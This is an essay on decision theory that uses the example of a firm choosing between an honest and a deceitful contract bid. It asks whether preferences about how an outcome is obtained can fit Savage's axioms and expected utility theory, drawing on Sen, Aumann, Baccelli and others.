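# Whether an Agent's Preferences May Depend on How an Outcome Is Obtained

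## Means, ends and the parts of a decision problem

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they may not know what their choices will lead to. Its standard rule ranks options by their possible results, weighting the value of each result by its probability. But people also care about how a result comes about. A candidate may want to win an election by persuading voters rather than by stuffing ballot boxes, and may still want this even if nobody could find out. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) called such concerns "process significance", meaning that preferences may depend on the process of choice itself, including who does the choosing. It is hard to say where such a preference belongs in a theory built from options and results, and whether an agent who has one can still choose consistently.

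### Acts, states and outcomes

Thoma's *Decision Theory* introduces the vocabulary with the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. An act is an option the agent can choose, such as going or staying at home. A state is a way the world might be in respects that the agent does not control and may be uncertain about, such as whether the boat is seaworthy. An act and a state together determine an outcome, such as a year on the boat with storm damage. The scheme comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* sets out what is still the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty. Savage called outcomes "consequences" and defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

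An agent prefers one option to another when she considers it more desirable or more worth choosing. Some economists identify preference with choice, so that an agent prefers whatever she picks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters here because two agents can make the same choice for different reasons, and a record of that choice alone will not show this.

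A utility is a number that stands for how much the agent wants an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of the state in which it occurs, and add up the results:

$$EU(A) = \sum_j p(S_j) \cdot u(O_j)$$

Here $O_j$ is the outcome of act $A$ in state $S_j$. In Thoma's example, the boat is seaworthy with probability one half. A year without storm damage has utility 200, a year with storm damage has utility 20, and life at home has utility 100. Going has an expected utility of 110 and staying has 100, so the agent should go.

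One standard way to assign utilities uses gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so a utility of 30 means nothing in isolation. But if a prize has a utility 100 higher than getting nothing, a utility difference of 30 is worth as much to the agent as a 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting the prize.

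Utility need not be pleasure, either. As Thoma points out, if rationality meant maximising one's own expected pleasure, nobody could rationally give up some of her own pleasure to make another person happier. Modern writers therefore tend to treat utility as the strength of a desire, or as a convenient way to represent preferences that satisfy certain consistency conditions. On both readings, expected utility theory does not restrict what an agent's ends can be. So nobody can dismiss a dislike of deceit merely because it is unprofitable or odd.

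### A firm that will not deceive

Suppose a firm is bidding for a contract worth 100. It can submit an honest bid or a deceitful one, which (say) overstates its experience. Utility equals money for this firm, so it values a half chance of 100 at exactly 50. Three states matter:

- In S1, which has probability 0.6, the rivals are weak and either bid wins.
- In S2, with probability 0.3, a rival is strong enough that only a deceitful bid wins.
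- In S3, with probability 0.1, the client has already settled on someone else and neither bid wins.

These states describe the client and the rivals. "The firm wins" would be a bad choice of state, because the firm's bid helps determine whether it wins, and Savage's theory requires the probabilities of the states to be the same whichever act the agent chooses.

| | S1 (0.6) | S2 (0.3) | S3 (0.1) | Expected utility |
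|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bid | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Deceitful bid | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

On these numbers the firm should deceive. It bids honestly.

Perhaps the firm is afraid of getting caught. Suppose a deceitful bid has a 0.2 chance of being exposed, whether it wins or loses, and exposure costs the firm 200 in fines and lost business. The expected loss is 40, which reduces the value of the deceitful bid to 50. This objection to deceit is instrumental: the firm avoids the means because of what follows from it. Decision theory can account for the objection by adding these omitted effects to the table, and the ordinary rule then recommends the honest bid. But the objection holds only while the expected loss is large enough. If the chance of exposure falls to 0.1, the deceitful bid is worth 70 and the firm chooses it over the honest one.

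A different firm would bid honestly even if exposure were impossible, the client got the same work at the same price, and nobody's trust in anybody changed. Its objection to dishonest bidding is non-instrumental. The firm has what one can call a preference about means, which is a preference about how an outcome comes about that remains even when all the consequences of the means are held fixed. Only this kind of objection raises a problem for the theory.

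Holding everything fixed is a stricter test than it may seem, because guilt is also an effect of lying and must be held fixed. If a director avoids deceit only because she would sleep badly afterwards, and would lie if a pill prevented her remorse, her objection is instrumental, though of an unusual sort. Someone who only wants to look honest, even to people who cannot harm her, also has an instrumental objection.

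Experiments on lying provide some evidence about whether anyone passes this test. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 studies with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. In the studies' shared basic design, a subject privately observes a random draw, such as a die roll, reports the result, and is paid in proportion to the report. The experimenter cannot tell whether any single report is true, so a subject who cares only about money should always report the best-paying result. On average, subjects gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The pattern held even when the payoffs were 500 times larger.

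It is harder to tell why they held back, since a wish to look honest could produce the same restraint. Abeler and colleagues tested many models to separate the possible motives. Under models in which people care only about a reputation for truthful reporting, subjects should often all give the same report, but this never happens in the pooled data. Under models with only a direct aversion to lying, the odds of a high-paying draw should not affect whether a subject lies. But when they raised those odds from 10 to 60 percent, the share of subjects who falsely reported a high-paying draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. Two models passed all the tests, and both combine a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest.

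That is fairly good evidence that many people have a preference about means alongside an instrumental one. But it comes from a simple setting without rivals or clients, where the experimenter usually supplied the money. The list of models that were not ruled out also depends on which ones the researchers thought to include.

### Two ways to score the objection

The simplest way to quantify the firm's objection is to subtract a cost *c* whenever it deceives, whether or not it wins. The deceitful bid is then worth 90 − *c*, and the firm refuses to make it if *c* exceeds 30. The model that Abeler and colleagues fit to their data includes a similar fixed cost of lying and a second cost that rises with the probability that the subject lied.

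Alternatively, the firm may mind deceit only when a deceitful bid wins. It then subtracts *d* from the value of the win, and subtracts nothing if the bid fails. A deceitful bid wins with probability 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 × (100 − *d*), or 90 − 0.9*d*, and the firm refuses to make one if *d* exceeds 33.3.

| Deceitful bid | S1 (0.6) | S2 (0.3) | S3 (0.1) | Expected utility | Firm refuses if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
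| Cost *c* for deceiving | 100 − *c* | 100 − *c* | −*c* | 90 − *c* | *c* > 30 |
| Cost *d* for winning by deceit | 100 − *d* | 100 − *d* | 0 | 90 − 0.9*d* | *d* > 33.3 |

The firm bears *d* even in S1, where an honest bid would also have won. If it minded lying only in S2, where the lie decides the outcome, *d* would have to exceed the contract's value of 100 before it refused to lie.

The difference between 30 and 33.3 matters little in this choice, but the two kinds of cost can lead to different decisions when the odds change. Suppose the probability of S1 falls to 0.06 and that of S2 to 0.03. Before any cost for deceit, an honest bid is now worth 6 and a deceitful one 9. A firm with *c* = 20 refuses to lie, because it would bear a cost of 20 for an expected gain of 3. A firm with *d* = 20 lies, because its deceitful bid is worth 0.09 × 80 = 7.2, which is more than 6. Under the original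 odds both firms would have lied, since a deceitful bid was worth 70 to the first and 72 to the second, compared with 60 for an honest bid.

More generally, suppose an honest bid wins with probability *p* and a deceitful one with probability *p* + *q*. The firm refuses to lie if *c* > 100*q*, or if *d* > 100*q*/(*p* + *q*). The threshold for *c* is proportional to *q*, the chance of winning that the lie adds, so it shrinks when *p* and *q* fall together. The threshold for *d* depends only on the ratio of *q* to *p*, so it stays at 33.3 in the long-shot case. An observer who watched the firm bid for enough contracts could in principle work out whether *c* or *d* applies.

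### Where the means can enter

A theorist can represent the firm's refusal in any of three parts of the decision problem, one of which is the outcome. The theorist splits the coarse outcome "contract won" into "contract won honestly" and "contract won by deceit", and the firm ranks the honest win higher. The cost *d* fits naturally here. Savage's definition of a consequence seems to allow this, since it covers "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned" (quoted in Bradley's *Decision Problems*, 2017). But his axioms, the conditions on preference from which he derived expected utility, may not.

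The means can also enter through the value of the act. Outcomes keep their coarse descriptions, and deceiving has its own negative value, which the firm adds to the value of the outcome. This is the natural reading of *c*, although a theorist could also move *c* into the outcomes by writing "contract lost after a deceitful bid" into S3.

Alternatively, the theorist can represent the refusal to deceive by removing the deceitful bid from the list of options. The firm then picks the best of what is left. Philosophers call such a limit on what the agent itself may do a side constraint. No number stands for the objection, so a bigger prize makes no difference. If the objection is instead a cost of *c* = 40, the firm lies once the contract is worth more than about 133, because a 0.3 better chance of winning is then worth more than 40. In *Decision Theory*, an earlier introduction to the field,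 Bradley (2014) accepts that an agent may need no decision table when morality or law already settles what to do. But he thinks that in such cases the great desirability or undesirability of some consequence, or the high probability of some event, outweighs everything else. On that view, an obligation to be honest would look more like a very large cost than like a missing option.

### Representation, rationality and cost

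Three questions about a firm like this one are easy to confuse: whether anyone can represent its preferences, whether those preferences are rational, and what they cost.

To represent an agent's preferences is to find utilities and probabilities such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. This is trivial for a single choice, where *c* = 40 is enough, but harder when the same numbers have to fit all of the agent's preferences. Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, took up this problem for ethical theories other than consequentialism (the view that only results make acts right or wrong). They argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of those theories, though other versions fit less easily. They also worry that a model may give the right verdicts but lose the motivation behind them. For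 example, the firm may refuse because it thinks a lie would wrong the client, but *c* = 40 doesn't record that reason.

A representation would also not show that the preferences are rational. Expected utility theory tests whether preferences cohere, and Thoma notes that anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves will find it incomplete. Such a person might ask why it makes sense to give something up for honesty when nobody is better off for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further puzzle that there are many ways to have consistent preferences, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

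The honest bid leaves the firm 30 poorer on average, but calling that a loss assumes that only money counts. If *c* is 40, the honest bid is worth 60 to the firm and the deceitful one 50, so the firm does better by its own standards when it refuses to deceive. A critic who thinks the refusal has a real drawback must point either to a series of choices that leaves the firm worse off by those standards, or to the assumptions that a theorist has to give up to allow the preference.

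## Why Savage's axioms exclude preferences about means

Savage's 1954 theorem derives an agent's beliefs and values from her preferences. If she can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and her ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, then exactly one probability function over the states, together with a utility function over the outcomes, represents her as maximising expected utility. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

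Savage's framework excludes a firm that gives up 30 in expected money to avoid a deceitful bid, at least when the only outcomes are "contract won" and "contract lost". The reason lies partly in the axioms and partly in Savage's definition of an act, which comes before them.

### From preferences to probabilities

Savage treats choices as bets. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than win the same prize on tails, we can safely conclude that she thinks heads more likely, but only if the prize is worth the same to her however the coin lands. Several of the axioms are meant to ensure this.

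Savage first derives a ranking of outcomes from preferences between constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. The firm ranks winning above losing if it prefers an act that wins the contract in S1, S2 and S3 to one that loses it in all three.

If two acts differ only in S2, the sure-thing principle (P2) requires the agent's preference between them to stay the same when the outcomes they share are replaced by other shared outcomes. The act she prefers *given* S2 can therefore be defined as the one she prefers when both acts have the same outcomes outside S2. Without P2, her preference could depend on what those shared outcomes were.

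State neutrality (P3) applies to every event (a set of states) that is not null. Savage calls an event null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, which he takes to mean that she is certain it will not happen. Given a non-null event, P3 requires her to prefer one outcome to another exactly when she prefers the first outcome's constant act to the second's. So if the firm prefers winning to losing overall, it must also prefer winning given S2.

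P4 requires that the size of the prize not affect which state the agent prefers to bet on. If she would rather win 100 in S1 than in S2, she must also prefer winning 10 in S1 to winning 10 in S2. Otherwise she would seem to consider S1 more likely than S2 when the prize is large and less likely when it is small.

Savage can now define belief in terms of preference: the agent considers one event more probable than another if she would rather stake the better of two outcomes on the first. P1 requires her preferences to be complete and transitive, and P5 requires her to prefer at least one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that P1 to P5 together make "more probable than" behave as it should. For example, no event ranks below an impossible one, and adding the same non-overlapping event to both sides of a comparison leaves the comparison unchanged. P6 in effect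 divides the states very finely, so that the ordering determines a unique probability for each event.

A constant act has the same outcome in every state, even a state that seems to rule that outcome out. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, illustrate this with Savage's example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One possible outcome is a six-egg omelet, so the constant act for that outcome must produce a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. In the bidding example, the constant act "contract won" wins the contract even in S3, where the client has already chosen someone else.

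Savage needs a constant act for every outcome only when he derives utilities. Gaifman and Liu point out that deriving probabilities requires just two, one better than the other. They show that the same two are enough for utilities in any problem with finitely many acts, events and outcomes. They give the better constant act a utility of 1 and the worse one a utility of 0. For any act ranked between these two, they find an event such that the agent is indifferent between the act and a bet that yields the better outcome if the event occurs and the worse one if it doesn't. The act's utility is the probability of that event. The firm's honest bid is already a bet of this kind on S1, with utility 0.6, and its deceitful bid is one on "S1 or S2", with utility 0.9.

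This removes most of the impossible acts, but the two that remain are still a problem for a preference about means. The firm has to say whether it prefers winning to losing without knowing how it would win, and if it objects to deceit, it might reasonably want to know that first.

### Two bids that win in the same states

Suppose the strong rival in S2 has a weakness that the client cares about, so that an honest bid wins there as well. The table then looks like this:

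| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bid | won | won | lost |
| Deceitful bid | won | won | lost |

Even a firm with very weak scruples would presumably bid honestly here, since lying gains it nothing. If deceiving reduces a bid's value to the firm by an amount *c* of just 1, the honest bid is worth 90 and the deceitful one 89.

In Savage's theory the firm cannot have this preference. Savage's acts are functions from states to outcomes, and two functions that assign the same outcome to every state are the same function. The table therefore lists one act twice under different names. To strictly prefer the honest bid, the firm would have to both rank this act at least as high as itself and not do so, which is a contradiction.

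This argument uses none of the axioms. A theorist who finds P3 too strong can drop it, along with P2 and P4, but the two bids will still be the same act. The theory allows the firm to submit the honest bid, but it cannot represent the firm as choosing that bid because it is honest.

Savage has a reasonable defence, since he meant outcomes to include everything that concerns the agent. If they do, two options with the same outcome in every state cannot differ in any way that matters to her, so treating them as one act loses nothing. His definition of an act therefore excludes preferences about means only when the means have been left out of the outcomes. Adding them may damage the rest of the theory, however, because Savage also requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, even impossible ones.

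### When only the deceitful bid wins

With the original numbers, the bids are different acts, because the deceitful bid wins in S2 and the honest one does not. The firm can now have a preference between them, but the axioms determine which one:

1. The bids have the same outcomes in S1 and S3, so by P2 the firm's preference between them depends only on S2.
2. In S2, the deceitful bid wins and the honest bid loses.
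3. The firm prefers the constant act "contract won" to the constant act "contract lost", and S2 is not null. By P3, it therefore prefers winning to losing given S2.
4. So it must prefer the deceitful bid.

Expected utility gives the same ranking, 90 to 60, but the argument doesn't depend on those numbers. It would still hold if S2 had a probability of one in a million, or if the contract were barely worth having. With coarse outcomes, the axioms rule out any reluctance to deceive that is strong enough to change the firm's bid, however small the gain from deceiving.

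Which axiom the honest firm violates depends on its other preferences. If it would rather lose than win in S2 whatever happens in the other states, because it associates winning there with lying, then P2 holds and P3 fails. But suppose the firm could also submit an honest specialist bid that wins only in S2, and that it prefers this bid to not bidding. Then it wants to win in S2 when it loses in S1 either way, but wants to lose in S2 when it wins in S1 either way, which violates P2. The firm has these preferences because one of the bids that wins in S2 is a lie and the other isn't, but the functions don't record which bid is the lie.

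P3 is probably the easier of the two to doubt. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, compares it to a rule that a society can prefer one thing to another only if every member does, with states as the members. The converse rule, that society must prefer whatever every member prefers, is much less controversial. Step 3 above relies on the more controversial rule, since it goes from an overall preference for winning to a preference for winning in S2. The firm can reply that it likes winning in general, except when it would have to lie.

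If we read the firm's choice as a bet, the honest bid stakes the contract on S1 and the deceitful bid stakes it on "S1 or S2". By Savage's definition of belief, a firm that prefers the honest bid considers S1 more probable than "S1 or S2", which is impossible. The firm doesn't believe this. It prefers the honest bid because it values an honest win more than a deceitful one, while the definition assumes that it values them equally.

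Savage's theory assumes that an outcome has the same value whatever state it occurs in and whatever act produces it. This assumption can be called *context-neutrality*, and Savage spread it over several parts of his theory. P3 requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state, and P4 requires the same of the agent's attitude to risk. Neutrality between acts comes mainly from the definition of an act, under which two acts can differ only in their outcomes. P2 extends this neutrality to acts that do differ, by preventing what an act yields in S1 from affecting the value of what it yields in S2.

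### Aumann's letter

In a letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann made a famous objection to the part of context-neutrality that concerns states. The letter was published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In Baccelli's version of the case, Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. A decision theorist offers Mr. Smith bets on the result to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. But money may not be worth the same to him if she dies. Economists call a utility function like his state-dependent.

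Baccelli considers four ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. In each, a sum of money *x* has utility *x* if she lives.

| Mr. Smith, if his wife dies | Utility of *x* if she dies | Axiom violated | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| becomes cautious | √*x* | P4 | likelihoods change with the stakes |
| gives up worldly goods | −*x* | P3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
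| stops caring about anything | constant | none | her death has probability zero |
| enjoys everything half as much | *x*/2 | none | survival is twice as likely as death |

The cautious Mr. Smith gives his wife an even chance of surviving. He compares a bet on her death with a bet on some event of probability 0.1 that can occur only if she lives. When the prize is 100, the second bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. When the prize is 9, the second bet is worth 0.9 and the bet on her death is worth 1.5, so his preference reverses. His beliefs are coherent throughout. Baccelli concludes that this way of measuring beliefs requires P4, but rationality does not.

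The Mr. Smith who gives up worldly goods is the closest match to the honest firm. He would rather bet on something impossible, and get nothing, than win money if his wife dies. A firm that would rather lose than win in S2 has the same structure of preferences, but it dislikes winning there because of the lie.

Baccelli reports that Savage replied by redescribing the outcomes. The outcome "$50" becomes two outcomes, "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", and Mr. Smith may value them as differently as he likes. Savage had already made a similar move in his book, in an example where a woman must buy either a tennis racquet or a bathing suit for a picnic without knowing whether there will be anywhere to swim. According to Gaifman and Liu, he said that the outcomes should be things like a refreshing swim with friends, since the value of merely owning a bathing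 suit depends on where the picnic is.

Baccelli objects that the reply goes too far. Savage presented P3 as a condition that someone's preferences might fail to meet, but if the description of every outcome includes the state in which it occurs, no case of state-dependent utility can violate P3. Yet economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, and they want a theory that lets them state this assumption.

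The reply also solves only part of the problem for preferences about means. If outcomes include the state, the firm can rank "contract won in S2" below "contract lost in S2" and bid honestly without violating P3. This works with the original numbers, where the firm can win in S2 only by deceit. But if both bids win in S1 and S2, both yield "contract won in S1" and "contract won in S2", so they are still a single act. The outcomes have to include the deceit to distinguish the two bids.

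### What an agent who satisfies the axioms may still care about

The third and fourth versions of Mr. Smith suggest that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms on coarse outcomes and still care about means. Both satisfy every axiom, yet they care a great deal about which state they are in. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli 2021) gives the general result.

Start with an agent whose preferences fit a probability function *p* and a utility function *u*. Choose any other probability function *q* that gives every state a positive probability, and define a new utility function for each state:

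$$v_i(x) = \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,u(x)$$

The expected utility of every act *f* then stays the same, because *q* cancels:

$$\sum_i p(s_i)\,u(f(s_i)) = \sum_i q(s_i)\,v_i(f(s_i))$$

Here is the calculation for the two bids, with *q* equal to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Each cell under a state shows that state's probability multiplied by the utility of winning in it, and losing has a utility of zero.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | Honest bid | Deceitful bid |
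|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's representation | 0.6 × 100 | 0.3 × 100 | 0.1 × 100 | 60 | 90 |
| An alternative | 0.3 × 200 | 0.6 × 50 | 0.1 × 100 | 60 | 90 |

The firm in the first row thinks the rivals are probably weak and values all wins equally. The firm in the second row expects a strong rival and values a win in S2, where it would have to lie, only a quarter as much as a win in S1. Both firms deceive, and because they would rank all acts identically, no observer could tell them apart by their choices between acts.

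Since *q* was arbitrary, the same trick can give any two agents who satisfy the axioms the same probabilities, even if they behave quite differently. We can be sure only that an agent gives positive probability to every event that is not null. She may give positive probability to a null event too, if she does not care what happens in it.

Her values are less open to reinterpretation, as long as utility depends only on states. The multiplier *p*/*q* is positive in every non-null state, so it preserves the order of the outcomes there and the order of the differences between them. The firm in the second row cares less about winning in S2, but it still prefers winning there to losing.

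Baccelli then lets both utility and probability vary with the act. The motivation is moral hazard, in which an agent can influence the events that determine her reward. For example, a manager can make high profits more likely, but only through effort she would rather avoid. If only the probabilities depended on the act, her preferences would violate Savage's axioms. But her dislike of the effort can exactly offset the better odds, and then her preferences satisfy the axioms.

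His numerical example is an act that pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states. An agent whose utility equals money, and who gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, values the act as highly as 25 for certain. A second agent, whose utility is the square root of money and whose probabilities for this act are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, values it equally, because her expected utility is 5, the square root of 25. She is more averse to risk than the first agent but also more optimistic, and the two differences offset each other.

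Like the manager's effort, deceit improves the odds but has a downside for the agent. Savage's representation values the deceitful bid at 0.9 × 100 = 90. A firm would also value it at 90 if it were certain that a deceitful bid would win but subtracted 10 from the value of winning by deceit. That certainty would be odd, since in S3 the client has settled on someone else before the bid arrives. But nothing in the firm's choices rules it out, because each act can have its own probabilities and utilities. Baccelli concludes that if such representations are allowed, choices do not determine the agent's beliefs or desires in any interesting way.

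So a firm can satisfy Savage's axioms on coarse outcomes and still dislike deceit. But this result doesn't apply to a firm that refuses to deceive, because all of the alternative representations fit the same preferences, which rank the deceitful bid above the honest one. A dislike of deceit can go undetected only if it doesn't change the firm's ranking of acts, either because the firm's beliefs compensate for it or because it is too weak. The alternative representations also can't distinguish two bids that win in the same states. Baccelli assigns probabilities and utilities to acts in Savage's sense, so two bids that are the same function have the same probabilities and utilities.

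The unique probability in Savage's theorem therefore depends on a convention, because it is unique only among representations in which utility is independent of both state and act. The axioms guarantee that such a representation exists, but not that it describes the agent correctly. A stronger axiom couldn't guarantee this either, since every axiom is a condition on preferences between acts, and the rival representations all imply the same preferences between acts. Baccelli quotes the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and his co-authors, who call state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

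The convention seems reasonable to me for predicting what the firm will do, since the simplest representation usually predicts as well as any other and there is little reason to prefer a complicated one. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the firm minds deceiving, because the representations differ on exactly that question.

Choices between acts are not enough evidence to find that out. In a survey of state-dependent preferences, Dreze and Rustichini reach the same conclusion about probabilities and suggest asking about hypothetical preferences instead. Baccelli describes a theorem by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler that uses this approach. The agent ranks lotteries over combinations of a state and an outcome, such as an even chance of "S1 and contract won" and "S2 and contract lost". Because the probabilities in each lottery are given, her own beliefs don't affect her ranking,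 which shows how much each outcome is worth to her in each state. Comparing these utilities with her ordinary preferences between acts then yields her probabilities.

The drawback is that nobody faces such a choice, because an agent acts on the beliefs she has and cannot choose how likely S2 is. Karni and Schmeidler, in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, rely instead on how an agent adjusts her preferences over acts when she learns something new about the states. Either kind of evidence could show that the firm values a win in S2 less than a win in S1. But "S2 and contract won" still doesn't mention deceit, so neither would show whether the firm minds the lie or something else about S2.

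## Describing the means as part of the outcome

The usual repair is to include in each outcome whether the agent used deceit. The coarse outcome "contract won" then splits into two finer ones, "contract won honestly" and "contract won by deceit", and "contract lost" splits in the same way.

Describing the means as part of the outcome fits the way decision theorists usually understand their models. As *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* argues, the standard theory assumes that the description of a decision problem already captures everything relevant to the agent. Including the means also changes what state neutrality (P3) rules out. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), a physics paper with an appendix on Savage, explains the axiom as saying that the agent "only cares about the payoff and not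 how he got it". If the payoff includes how he got it, an agent can care about the means and still satisfy P3.

### Sen's comprehensive outcomes

Sen drew the same distinction in more general terms. A *culmination outcome* is what the agent ends up with, apart from how it came about. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process of choice. One of his examples is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted if the host put her in it, but won't rush to take it herself. Being given the best chair and grabbing it are different comprehensive outcomes, and she can rank an ordinary chair between them. If we looked only at where people end up sitting, we would miss this difference, and she would seem to turn down what she wants most.

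Sen introduces comprehensive outcomes to show that the guest may still be maximising. She picks the best available option in her ranking, and an observer who thinks otherwise has left something out of that ranking. Sen also discusses people who have to choose before they have finished comparing their options, and argues that maximisation, suitably formulated, can accommodate them too. Describing outcomes in more detail doesn't help with unfinished comparisons.

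Describing the means as part of the outcome raises few problems when an agent knows what each option will lead to. Some utility function represents any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options, whatever the options are. So a person who prefers honest success to an ordinary failure, and an ordinary failure to success by deceit, counts as a utility maximiser. More difficulties arise when she is uncertain about the state of the world.

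### The two bids again

The bidding firm now has four outcomes to rank. Suppose deceit lowers an outcome's value to the firm by 40, whether or not it wins. An honest win is then worth 100, a win by deceit 60, an honest loss 0 and a loss after deceit −40.

| | S1 (0.6) | S2 (0.3) | S3 (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bid | won honestly: 100 | lost honestly: 0 | lost honestly: 0 | 60 |
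| Deceitful bid | won by deceit: 60 | won by deceit: 60 | lost after deceit: −40 | 50 |

The honest bid maximises expected utility. The argument that the firm must deceive no longer applies, because the bids now differ in all three states and the sure-thing principle (P2) cannot reduce the choice to S2. P2 still holds for acts that share an outcome in some state, since that outcome adds the same amount to each act's expected utility. P3 holds because each fine outcome has the same utility in every state.

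The honest specialist bid, which wins only in S2, is no longer a problem either. In S2 it yields "contract won honestly", while the deceitful bid yields "contract won by deceit", so the firm can welcome the first outcome and not the second. Fine outcomes also distinguish between two bids that win in exactly the same states. If the honest bid also won in S2, it would be worth 90 and the deceitful bid 50.

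This firm would still lie if it knew it was in S2, because a win by deceit is worth 60 to it and an honest loss is worth nothing. It bids honestly because it doesn't know which state it is in, and in S1 and S3 the lie would cost 40 and gain nothing. A firm that refuses to lie even when it knows that only a lie can win must put the cost of lying above 100. At a cost of 120, a win by deceit is worth −20, which is less than an honest loss. P2 and P3 hold for that firm too.

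### Acts that nobody could perform

Including the means in the outcome creates a difficulty because Savage requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states. The philosopher John Broome called this requirement the *rectangular field assumption* in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. When outcomes are described this finely, the firm must have preferences about some very strange acts.

One of them yields "contract won honestly" in S3, where no bid wins. Another yields "contract won honestly" in S1 and "contract won by deceit" in S2. The firm has to bid before it knows the state, so whether it lies cannot depend on how strong its rivals are.

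The mixed act is less absurd than the win in S3. A firm could hire an agent who knew the rivals and tell him to lie only if he had to. But the firm in the example has no such agent, and it must still rank the act for Savage's theorem to apply.

A count shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose that any pattern of wins and losses in S1 and S2 could result from some bid, honest or deceitful, that no bid wins in S3, and that no bid is honest in one state and deceitful in another.

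| What the outcomes mention | Outcomes | Acts the firm must rank | Acts it could perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it won | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Whether it won, and how | 4 | 64 | 8 |
| Whether it won, how, and in which state | 12 | 1,728 | 8 |

With coarse outcomes, half the acts on the list are possible. When the outcomes mention the means, only one in eight is possible. In the last row, which follows Savage's reply to Aumann, the share falls to one in 216. No possible act in that row is constant, because "contract won honestly in S1" cannot occur in S2.

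The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension within Savage's framework and illustrates it with a choice between cocoa and lemonade. Lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones, so P3 is plausible only if the outcomes specify the weather, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But the rectangular field assumption then requires some act to yield that outcome when the weather is cold, which makes the assumption harder to believe.

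P2 adds to the pressure because it is plausible only if each outcome records every way its value depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the firm finds an honest loss more bitter when a lie would have won. The outcomes must then include "lost honestly, though a lie would have won", and some act must yield this outcome in S3, even though a lie would have lost there too.

Some philosophers regard nonsensical acts as the main problem with Savage's result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, which cites James Joyce. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* turns this complaint into a requirement, called austerity, that a theory should leave out whatever the agent considers impossible. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) still assumes that the agent ranks every act with finitely many outcomes, while letting the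 outcomes contain everything she cares about. An agent who cares about means will find it hard to meet both conditions.

### Ranking impossible acts anyway

The strange acts may do no harm. Dreier (1996) argues in *Rational Preference* that they matter less than critics suppose. The argument is part of an inquiry into what "utility" could mean if decision theory is a theory of practical rationality. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) similarly argues that a theorist can add hypothetical options without forcing the agent to change any of her original preferences.

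That isn't always true with coarse outcomes, because a firm that prefers the honest bid violates the axioms, and adding options cannot undo the violation. It is true of our firm with fine outcomes, because the four utilities determine the value of each of the 64 acts. The mixed act that wins honestly in S1, wins by deceit in S2 and loses honestly in S3 is worth 60 + 18 + 0 = 78, more than either real bid. This ranking makes sense for a firm that wants to avoid needless lies.

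The firm doesn't even have to form these preferences. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that an agent could fill any gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules. The firm can have no preference about an honest win in S3 and still meet this requirement. So the defence works as far as consistency goes, since an objection to deceit is not incoherent just because Savage's list contains acts that nobody could perform.

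But Savage also wanted to derive the agent's beliefs and values from her preferences, and for this the invented rankings do matter. Compare a confident firm, with the probabilities used so far and a cost of 40 for deceiving, with a doubtful firm. The doubtful firm gives S1 a probability of 0.3, S2 0.15 and S3 0.55, and its cost for deceiving is only 20. Here is how they value the eight bids that someone could actually make:

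| The bid wins in | Honest, confident firm | Deceitful, confident firm | Honest, doubtful firm | Deceitful, doubtful firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither S1 nor S2 | 0 | −40 | 0 | −20 |
| S1 only | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| S2 only | 30 | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| S1 and S2 | 90 | 50 | 45 | 25 |

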